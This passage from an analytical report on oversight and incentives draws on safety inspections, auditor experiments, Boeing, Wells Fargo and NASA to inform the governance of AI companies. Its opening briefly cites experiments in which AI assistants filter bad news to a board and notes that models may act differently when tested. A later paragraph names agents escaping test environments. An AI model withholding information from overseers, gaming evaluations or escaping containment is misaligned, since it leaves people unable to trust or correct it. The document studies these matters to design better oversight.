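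The firms were also much simpler than real ones. The assistant at the cleaning-products company saw one document at a time and had no previous dealings with the people who wrote it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the findings apply to human staff. A model reads its objective before every task, whereas employees learn to discount slogans and respond to pay, promotion and the opinion of colleagues. Fear of losing their jobs could also make employees filter bad news to the board more than models do, but some may care enough about the danger to go to a regulator. Field studies of pay and monitoring are better evidence about people. The experiments are more direct evidence about the agents that already do part of an AI company's work, although researchers still need to repeat them with the models that the companies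 now use.

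## Field experiments and statistics from other organisations

Researchers have run experiments with factories, auditors and government offices that are similar to assigning stricter boards at random, which nobody can do with AI companies. These experiments deal mostly with oversight. Much of the evidence on objectives comes from comparing organisations that chose their own owners, goals or pay schemes, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

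### Workplace safety inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Relative to the comparison firms, annual injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

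The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims, not from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order employers to fill them, so a log can show more injuries after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Levine testified to Congress in 2012 that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An AI company that starts to monitor its agents properly will probably report more incidents for the same reason.

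Levine and his colleagues did not have the list from which the regulator drew its firms, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor's review therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate, although Levine called it a randomised controlled trial.

A later study of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a real lottery to select workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being drawn for inspection led to 3 percent fewer injuries that kept people off work over about four years. Inspectors visited only about 80 percent of the workplaces drawn, so the effect of a visit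 was closer to 4 percent. The p-value was 0.07, and Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger effect of 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from the comparison group, since inspectors visited 24 percent of those workplaces within the next three years. This narrowed the contrast between the groups, and the researchers tried to adjust for it in their working paper.

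Inspections look cheap even on the smaller estimate. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury avoided on the funder's figures and $1,400 on the published ones, excluding what employers spent on repairs. Neither study found harm to the businesses, but in California the plausible effect on sales ranged from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, which does not rule out a moderate loss.

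Inspections also seem to have saved employers money. At the California firms, the fall in claims was worth about $33,000 per firm over five years. Levine puts the total saving at $98,000 to $197,000, using an insurer's survey of executives to estimate indirect costs such as lost production. If these figures are even roughly right, many firms were neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. They already had a financial reason to act but lacked information or attention, which is a competence problem. Inspectors who knew what to look for reduced that problem without changing anyone's goals.

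### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An inspection is of little use if the inspector hides what he finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court ruled in 1996 that highly polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

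The safeguards did not work. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. An audit often cost less than collecting the samples would have, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

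- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

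Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The changes cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly on the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. The rules had required every audit team to have degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, but this training had not kept the auditors honest. This counts against relying on professional values alone when a client pays the auditor.

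About six months after the last audits, the plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the regulator rarely punished small violations. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in under 10 percent of cases. When a plant emitted more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only if its managers expected the regulator to act on them.

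The average also depends heavily on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. Limiting the influence of those readings shrinks the effect by a third to a half, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine. They also warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had run longer.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this comparison over time wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked his work, and checks would achieve less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. The package applied both remedies to the overseers. The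 engineers monitored the auditors, and the new pay rules changed what the auditors gained from telling the truth.

Under the White House accord, AI companies choose their own outside auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. Repeating an evaluation should in one respect be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a second team can test the same model, while a plant's waste water changes from day to day. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

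The engineers in Gujarat also knew what to measure, but two AI evaluators could agree on every test result and both miss a danger that none of the tests covers. Independent payment would remove the evaluators' conflict of interest but would not make them better at finding unknown risks.

### Random inspections against chosen ones

The same regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly.

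The extra visits were assigned at random, so they were poorly targeted and found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Officials choosing for themselves visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They got this estimate by simulating the regulator's decisions in a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling inspections did little.

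Evidence from OSHA's lottery supports the same conclusion. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimate that the same number of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if OSHA had used predictions to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. A regulator that struggles to predict which workplaces will respond to a visit can therefore focus on the most dangerous ones.

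Officials can use discretion to spare a friend, but the Gujarat trials suggest that it matters whose discretion a reform removes. Plants that could choose their own auditors bought good results, and taking that choice away helped. Officials mostly used their discretion over where to inspect to find heavy polluters, even though their information was poor.

An AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to watch, but each runs more tests, training runs and internal agents than an inspector could follow. A statute that requires the same review of every model at the same stage would resemble the random visits. An inspector free to choose which training runs to examine could achieve more, if he knows enough to recognise which ones warrant concern.

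### What control costs

Oversight can also make people worse at their jobs. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officials who buy routine supplies for public offices. A separate monitor has to approve their purchases. The researchers gave some officials more autonomy from the monitor, some a bonus for good performance and some both.

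Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officials paid by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. It helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus had little effect unless the monitor approved purchases without delay. An official who stands to gain from a good purchase can do little while waiting for someone else's approval, so a badly run approval process can cancel the benefit of a better objective.

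The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *Autonomy*, concludes that checking purchases in advance probably does more harm than good in many places. It suggests giving greater autonomy and auditing rigorously afterwards. This suits decisions that an organisation can reverse or punish later, such as overpaying for stationery, but not the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Inside an AI company, the Punjab result is a better guide to approving ordinary research than to approving launches.

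Evidence from Nigeria's civil service is consistent with this but weaker. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects with a survey of management in the 63 organisations responsible for them. Organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. These practices were not assigned at random, however. Managers may monitor most closely when a project is already failing, and ministries may give staff more autonomy because the staff are good.

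A well-known laboratory experiment gives a psychological reason to expect control to backfire. One student, the agent, decides how much of his money to give to another, the principal, who can set a minimum. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) that many agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and that principals lost more from this than they gained by forcing selfish agents to pay.

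Later experiments confirm that control causes resentment, but not that the effect is as large as the original study found. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 students. Some agents gave less under control, but usually not enough to cancel its benefits. Yet when the students answered questions about their motivation in imaginary jobs, their answers resembled those in the original study. In another experiment, with 228 students whose choices did not affect anybody's pay, control again did more harm than good. What people say about how monitoring would affect them is therefore an unreliable guide to what they do when money is at stake. If researchers predict in a staff survey that a new review process will ruin their motivation, the company should give that prediction less weight but not ignore it.

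How an overseer imposes control also matters. In *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, agents resisted control even when they and the principal stood to gain from the same outcome, but they resisted less when the restriction was a general rule that applied to everyone. If the same holds at AI companies, a safety review that every model must pass would cause less resentment than one that executives impose on a particular team. However, students passing small sums to strangers are in a very different position from engineers who have spent a year on a model, and the experiments provide little evidence about effects that build up over a career.

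### Putting a price on harm

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised test of objective-setting, also in Gujarat, at 318 large coal-burning plants around the city of Surat. The regulator ordered all the plants to install devices that measure particulate emissions continuously. A lottery then placed 162 in a market for emission permits and left the others under the existing limits.

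In the market, the regulator capped the plants' total emissions, gave away 80 percent of the permits and auctioned the rest. A plant that polluted less could sell its spare permits, and one that polluted more had to buy permits or pay a fine. Between 2019 and 2021, plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others. The plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time, whereas compliance with the old limits had been 66 percent. The researchers also estimate that the market reduced the cost of reaching a given level of emissions by 11 percent, because the plants that could cut pollution cheaply cut more.

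The groups differed in more than price. The cap turned out to be stricter than the old limits, and the regulator tightened it further after seeing how cheaply plants could comply. Under the old system, officials could not use continuous readings as legal grounds for a penalty. Plants in the market therefore faced a price, a stricter target and consequences for what the devices recorded, while the comparison plants had the devices but none of these.

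The price depended on oversight from the beginning. India had no technical standards for the devices until 2013, and the market could not open until they were in use. The regulator also fined a couple of plants in the first trading period, which showed the rest that it would enforce the rules. A legislature could not yet charge AI companies for risk in the same way, because nobody can measure a model's risk in a unit comparable to kilograms of dust. It could more easily charge for events that monitoring systems record, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, provided the company did not control the records.

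### Earnings pressure, ownership and pay

Pressure from investors may make a company less safe even when nobody decides to accept more risk. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that American companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed or comfortably beat them. The companies that met or just beat forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers were pushing staff harder and cutting safety budgets to reach the target.

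The study is correlational, so another factor, such as an unexpectedly busy quarter, could have raised both profits and injuries. But the pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where insurance premiums rose more sharply with injury claims. A union oversees the company and a premium puts a price on harm, so each remedy seems to have reduced the pressure. The finding has become more relevant to Anthropic since its listing, because analysts now publish forecasts that it can narrowly miss.

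Nursing homes offer better evidence about ownership. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow heavily to buy a business and aim to sell it at a profit within several years. For short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, going to one of these homes raised the chance of dying within about three months by roughly 10 percent. The homes also cut nursing staff.

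Sicker patients might have gone to different homes, which would make a simple comparison of death rates misleading. The researchers therefore used the distance between patients and homes, which strongly affects where people go but should not affect how ill they are. This makes the result closer to a causal estimate than the injury statistics are. Most American nursing homes already operated for profit, so the result reflects the buyers' more intense pursuit of profit rather than a difference between profit and charity. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that strong incentives will do most damage in a business like this, where customers find quality hard to judge.

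Comparisons between nonprofit and for-profit homes are much more common and less conclusive. Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 of them in 2009. In 40 studies, all the statistically significant differences in quality favoured nonprofit homes, and in 3 they all favoured for-profit ones. The remaining studies were mixed or found no clear difference. Nonprofit homes can differ from for-profit ones in their location, patients and income from donations, so their objective may not be the reason they do better on average. The mixed results are also consistent with some for-profit homes being good and some nonprofit homes being bad.

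Studies of executive pay have the same weakness. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) found that large American companies that began linking executives' pay to social and environmental measures later reduced their emissions. But a board that links pay to these measures may already be planning to cut emissions, and could have done so without the link.

Safety bonuses can also fail because they reward the wrong measure. In April 2010, an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. Transocean's executive bonuses depended partly on safety, which the company judged by the rate and potential severity of its recorded incidents. It told shareholders that 2010 was its best year for safety by those measures, and it paid part of the safety bonus. Because the bonus rewarded a low rate of ordinary accidents, it gave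 executives little reason to worry about a rare disaster. An AI company that tied bonuses to how few harmful answers its chatbot gives could likewise give executives little reason to worry about losing control of its AI.

The effect of becoming a public benefit corporation is even harder to isolate, because no regulator assigns legal forms at random, as Gujarat did with auditors. Founders who choose that form probably already care more about a public mission, so their companies might behave better even without it. Comparing the same company before and after it converts removes some of these differences, but other things tend to change at the same time, as they did at OpenAI.

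### How closely these organisations resemble an AI company

Polluters' incentives are the closest match to those of an AI company, because most of the harm falls on people who aren't owners, staff or customers. A company that injures its own workers pays for some of the damage through insurance and lost production, so the companies inspected in California may already have had some reason to fix the hazards inspectors found. An AI company that endangers outsiders has less reason to do so. The Gujarat trials show that oversight can work even when outsiders bear most of the harm, if the inspector's income doesn't depend on the company and the regulator acts on the reports.

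The harms at these organisations and at AI companies are much less alike. Factories emit dust every day and thousands of workers are hurt every year, so researchers could detect effects of a few percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent fall in accidents, a study with two groups of equal size would need about 1,850 accidents in the comparison group. If that group contained six AI companies with one serious accident a year each, the study would take about 300 years. Detecting a reform that halved the number of accidents would still take about eight years.

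Studies of AI companies will therefore have to use more frequent events, such as false statements in safety reports, escapes from test environments or warnings that never reach the board. Nobody knows how well these predict a disaster, and Transocean's record is a reason to doubt that all of them do. The Gujarat trial used an intermediate measure that was clearly connected to the final harm, since a regulator who receives false readings can't find the worst polluters. A similar measure for AI is whether evaluators report what they find. A government could test this in the same way, by having a second team repeat a random sample of evaluations.

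The staff's work also differs. Buying stationery and measuring waste water have known methods, whereas much AI safety research is closer to the work of Ouchi's research laboratory. Autonomy could be more valuable in AI safety research than in Punjab, because the researchers know far more than their monitors, but it could also be more dangerous, because a monitor who checks afterwards may find a mistake too late.

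## Boeing, Wells Fargo and NASA after their failures

Official inquiries provide the best evidence on disasters too rare for randomised trials, because investigators can read internal emails and question managers. Boeing, Wells Fargo and NASA each went through such inquiries and then changed both their oversight and their objectives. The order of the changes gives some indication of what each change achieved.

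### Boeing's staff as the regulator's inspectors

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after takeoff. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both cases, a new flight-control program called MCAS responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

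The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it doesn't check every part itself. It authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check on its behalf that the design meets its rules, an arrangement called delegated certification. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

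In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but none told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so. In 2015, another authorised employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the plane went into service with that weakness.

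Boeing's commercial objectives gave its staff reasons to play down MCAS. The company had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off the price of each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and after the first flight Boeing gave Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

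Some of the people with authority also knew too little. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual didn't know about the redesign. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority without real authority, and Boeing's interest in avoiding extra training helped keep them uninformed.

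Blaming the airlines explains the first crash better than the second. The Lion Air crew that flew the plane the day before it crashed regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. A Lion Air mechanic also supplied photographs of a sensor repair that actually showed a different plane. Better maintenance and record-keeping might well have prevented that crash. But the Ethiopian plane had no known technical problems before its last flight, and both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Boeing's design also let one faulty sensor bring down a plane, so safety depended on every airline avoiding such mistakes.

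### A safety committee, then the door plug

Boeing's board created a permanent committee to oversee aerospace safety in August 2019. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it. The next month, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Shareholders also sued the directors, alleging that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety before the crashes. That case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so it cost the directors little.

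On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Four bolts were missing from the panel. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened it during repairs without creating the record that would have prompted someone to check the bolts. The panel had gradually moved upward on earlier flights, according to Manufacturing Dive.

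The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, so it could criticise the FAA as freely as Boeing. Its report, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its factory workers. It adds that the FAA had not made Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" breaches of the process for removing parts. The FAA ran more than 50 audits of Boeing's manufacturing a year, but PBS reports that it had no clear standards for what the audits should cover. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025), the FAA also discarded its records after five years, which made recurring faults harder to recognise.

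The board's safety committee was therefore not enough to prevent a basic manufacturing error, though it may have caught others. Directors learn about missing paperwork on a factory floor only if someone below them collects the cases and notices the pattern. Boeing had a safety management system to do this. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) concludes that the system was inadequate and that the FAA did not formally oversee it in the two years before the accident.

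Inexperience may explain the door plug failure better than greed does. PBS notes that many of Boeing's workers had joined after the crashes and the pandemic and had less experience than earlier staff, and that the company had no clear standards for on-the-job training. The NTSB made eight new recommendations to Boeing, covering matters such as training, removal records and a safer plug design, but none concerning pay or production targets.

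But production pressure can cause inexperience, because a company that is rushing has less time to train people. In June 2018, before either crash, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, wrote to the general manager of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality. Pierson later testified that when he suggested a temporary halt to production, as the military would have ordered, the manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization"; Boeing increased production instead.

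### The production cap and the new bonuses

After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It allowed 42 from October 2025 and, after a further review, 47 from May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. The difference between 38 and 47 planes a month is 108 planes a year, and Boeing had orders for more than 6,200 commercial aircraft, so the cap gave its managers a commercial reason to satisfy the inspectors. Oversight here worked partly by changing what the company gained from safety, and nobody had to put a dollar value on each defect.

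The cap appears to have affected how Boeing plans to grow. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, says that Renton can't build 57 planes a month "with our current safety and quality processes", and Boeing has opened another production line in Everett. As of 23 November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from that line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). However, the cap didn't limit output for much of 2024, when Boeing built fewer than 38 planes a month, partly because of a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

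Boeing changed its objectives at about the same time. For 2024, it raised the weight of safety and quality to 60 percent of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft business, where financial results had previously made up 75 percent. Since 2025, a single company-wide score has set the bonuses of executives and much of the workforce, according to Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026). A shared score gives one factory less reason to pass its problems to another, but a mechanic's extra care has almost no effect on her own bonus.

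Boeing executives' long-term pay still depends mainly on financial results. According to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, part of a Boeing filing, the number of shares they receive from their 2024 awards ranges from zero to twice the target, depending on free cash flow over three years. Boeing can cut the payout by 25 percent, or to nothing, if it doesn't complete two product-safety goals on time. An executive with a target of 1,000 shares who earns the maximum for cash flow but takes the 25 percent cut still receives 1,500 shares. That is more than the 1,000 he would get for hitting the cash target and both safety goals, so only the full cut reliably makes neglecting safety unprofitable.

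The NTSB said in June 2025 that both Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes since the accident. On 20 October 2026, the FAA approved the long-delayed MAX 10 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). These suggest that inspectors were satisfied, but they don't measure how many planes leave the factory with hidden faults.

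No one can say how much of the improvement came from the bonuses, because the cap, the bonuses, closer inspection and new senior managers all arrived in 2024, and the new workers have also had time to gain experience. The performance period for the 2024 share awards does not end until 31 December 2026, so no executive had lost shares for missing the safety goals when the NTSB noted the improvement, though the prospect of losing them could still have influenced executives.

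### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo gave its branches sales targets for products such as checking accounts and credit cards. Senior managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Staff who fell short risked criticism or dismissal, and some opened accounts that customers had not authorised. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), an inquiry by the bank's independent directors, identified the sales culture and performance management system as the root cause. Employees who broke the rules blamed pressure to sell more often than the hope of a bonus, so changing only the bonus formula would have left much of that pressure in place.

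Wells Fargo's directors had several warnings. After a newspaper reported on abuses in Los Angeles in December 2013, management began listing sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" in its reports to the board. The board supported $60 million in extra funding for the central risk department in 2014. But management reported that the problem was easing, and in February 2015 it lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium.

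In May 2015, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo, and the board's risk committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed. Managers put the number at about 230. The bank's investigators had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations over sales practices in 2013 and 2014. An earlier draft of the presentation had disclosed that about 1 percent of staff in the regional bank had lost their jobs for this reason. Someone deleted that figure during a conference call, and no participant the inquiry interviewed could remember why.

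The directors first received accurate annual figures in May 2016. In September, they learned from the bank's settlements with regulators that it had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011. The experiment with AI assistants at a cleaning-products company would predict this failure, except that Wells Fargo's managers left out a figure the directors had asked for. A bigger risk department did not solve the problem, because its head depended on the retail bank's own risk officer for information.

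Poor information doesn't excuse the directors entirely. By October 2015 many of them had serious doubts about Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, but she stayed in charge until the end of July 2016. The directors' own inquiry found that they should have pressed the chief executive harder to replace her. And 230 dismissals should have made them question the targets.

Critics blamed the board more than its own inquiry did. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the inquiry had failed to get at the root causes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the inquiry only nominally independent. The bank published the report two weeks before shareholders voted on the directors, and the proxy adviser ISS had recommended voting against all four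 who led the inquiry. Those four had an obvious reason to stress what managers had hidden from them. The story of the deleted figure is still credible because it rests on emails and exact numbers that others could check.

### What ending the targets fixed

On 13 September 2016, five days after the settlements, Wells Fargo announced that it would end its retail sales targets. In January 2017 it introduced bonuses based on customer service. The board also cancelled or took back more than $180 million of senior managers' pay.

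The best available measure of unwanted accounts is the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as the targets became harder to meet, then recovered to above 95 percent by 2016. Most of the recovery therefore came before the bank ended the targets. From 2013, the bank raised the targets more slowly and watched its staff more closely, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

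Employees could also manipulate this measure. About 30 percent of the 230 dismissals that managers reported in 2015 were for simulated funding, in which employees made new accounts look as if customers were using them. Close monitoring of deposits might have led some employees to fake deposits as well as accounts. Ending the targets removed the reason to fake either one, which more monitoring could not do.

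But in this case, the change of objective depended on oversight from outside the company. Regional managers had complained about the bank's targets for years, and Tolstedt's team had made only small changes because it feared losing sales. The bank gave up the targets only after a newspaper, a city attorney and two federal regulators made the problem too public and expensive to ignore.

### Seven more years of supervision

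The Federal Reserve imposed its own penalty on 2 February 2018, nearly 17 months after the bank announced the end of the targets. It barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) gives as $1.95 trillion in assets. The penalty was for much more than the fake accounts. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had put growth first and had no effective system for managing risk across the firm, so serious breaches did not reach the board. The Federal Reserve told every director in writing that the board had not met its expectations, and the bank agreed to replace four of them that year.

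Ending the branch sales targets couldn't fix any of this in the bank's other businesses. House Financial Services Committee Democrats criticised the end of the cap in a June 2025 letter, which lists later cases that had little to do with branch targets, including a $385 million settlement over insurance and a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. The bank needed people who could find problems in every business and report them to the top without the consent of the managers responsible. It had to build that system, have outside reviewers assess it and convince the Federal Reserve that it worked.

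The Federal Reserve removed its cap on Wells Fargo's assets on 3 June 2025, after seven years and four months (Federal Reserve, 2025). On 5 March 2026 it ended the rest of the order that had imposed the cap, noting that the work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

A limit on growth costs a company more each year that its competitors expand, whereas a fine costs it once, so managers gain by finishing the repairs whatever they think of the regulator. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision until February 2025, credited the repairs at Wells Fargo to its management, its board and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). He was partly judging his own work, but his explanation fits the order of events, since the bank's managers and directors had promised reforms before 2018 and completed them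 while the growth cap was in force.

It is harder to tell why the cap lasted seven years. The repairs may have needed that long, the bank may have worked slowly, or officials may have kept the cap longer than necessary because the public would have blamed them for another scandal but not for a smaller bank. No similar bank went through the same repairs without a cap, so the case can't show how much faster or better the cap made them.

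### NASA without shareholders

NASA is a government agency with no shareholders or profits, so its disasters test the claim that profit is the root cause of safety failures. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

Challenger broke apart because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals were supposed to close these joints, but engineers had been finding damaged seals since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised waiting because cold weather could stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

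In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed these decisions to what she called the normalisation of deviance. Under the original design, gas was not supposed to damage the seals at all. When it did and the shuttle still came back safely, engineers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. They then compared the next case with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of tight budgets and schedules had influenced what they regarded as normal. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

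The same thing happened with Columbia. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing and made a hole that let in hot gas on the return. The specifications did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable images. Managers had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them.

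Schedule pressure contributed to this. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The screensaver served much the same purpose as Boeing's clock. Congress and the White House controlled NASA's budget and doubted that the agency could contain its costs, so missing the deadline would have damaged its credibility with them.

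Safety and schedule can therefore conflict dangerously even without a profit motive. NASA's contractors did want profits, and Thiokol's managers had an important customer to please, but NASA's own managers applied much of the pressure to launch. Profit can still be a dangerous motive, since Boeing stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars under its contract with Southwest if training was required. But the NASA case suggests that an AI laboratory without shareholders could still take risks to please its funders or to reach a milestone before a rival.

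### An independent technical authority

The presidential commission on Challenger had recommended both remedies in 1986: an independent safety office that reported to the head of NASA, and a flight schedule that matched the agency's resources. NASA created the office, but the Columbia inquiry found that its head had no direct authority over the programmes' safety work, which still depended on money from the programmes and NASA's field centres. The programmes and centres could therefore influence how much the safety staff checked them.

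In August 2003, the Columbia inquiry proposed a stronger arrangement, in which an independent technical authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This last condition matters as much as the formal powers, because a manager who must launch on time has a reason to see damaged foam as normal. The authority would combine oversight of the programme with a different objective for the overseers.

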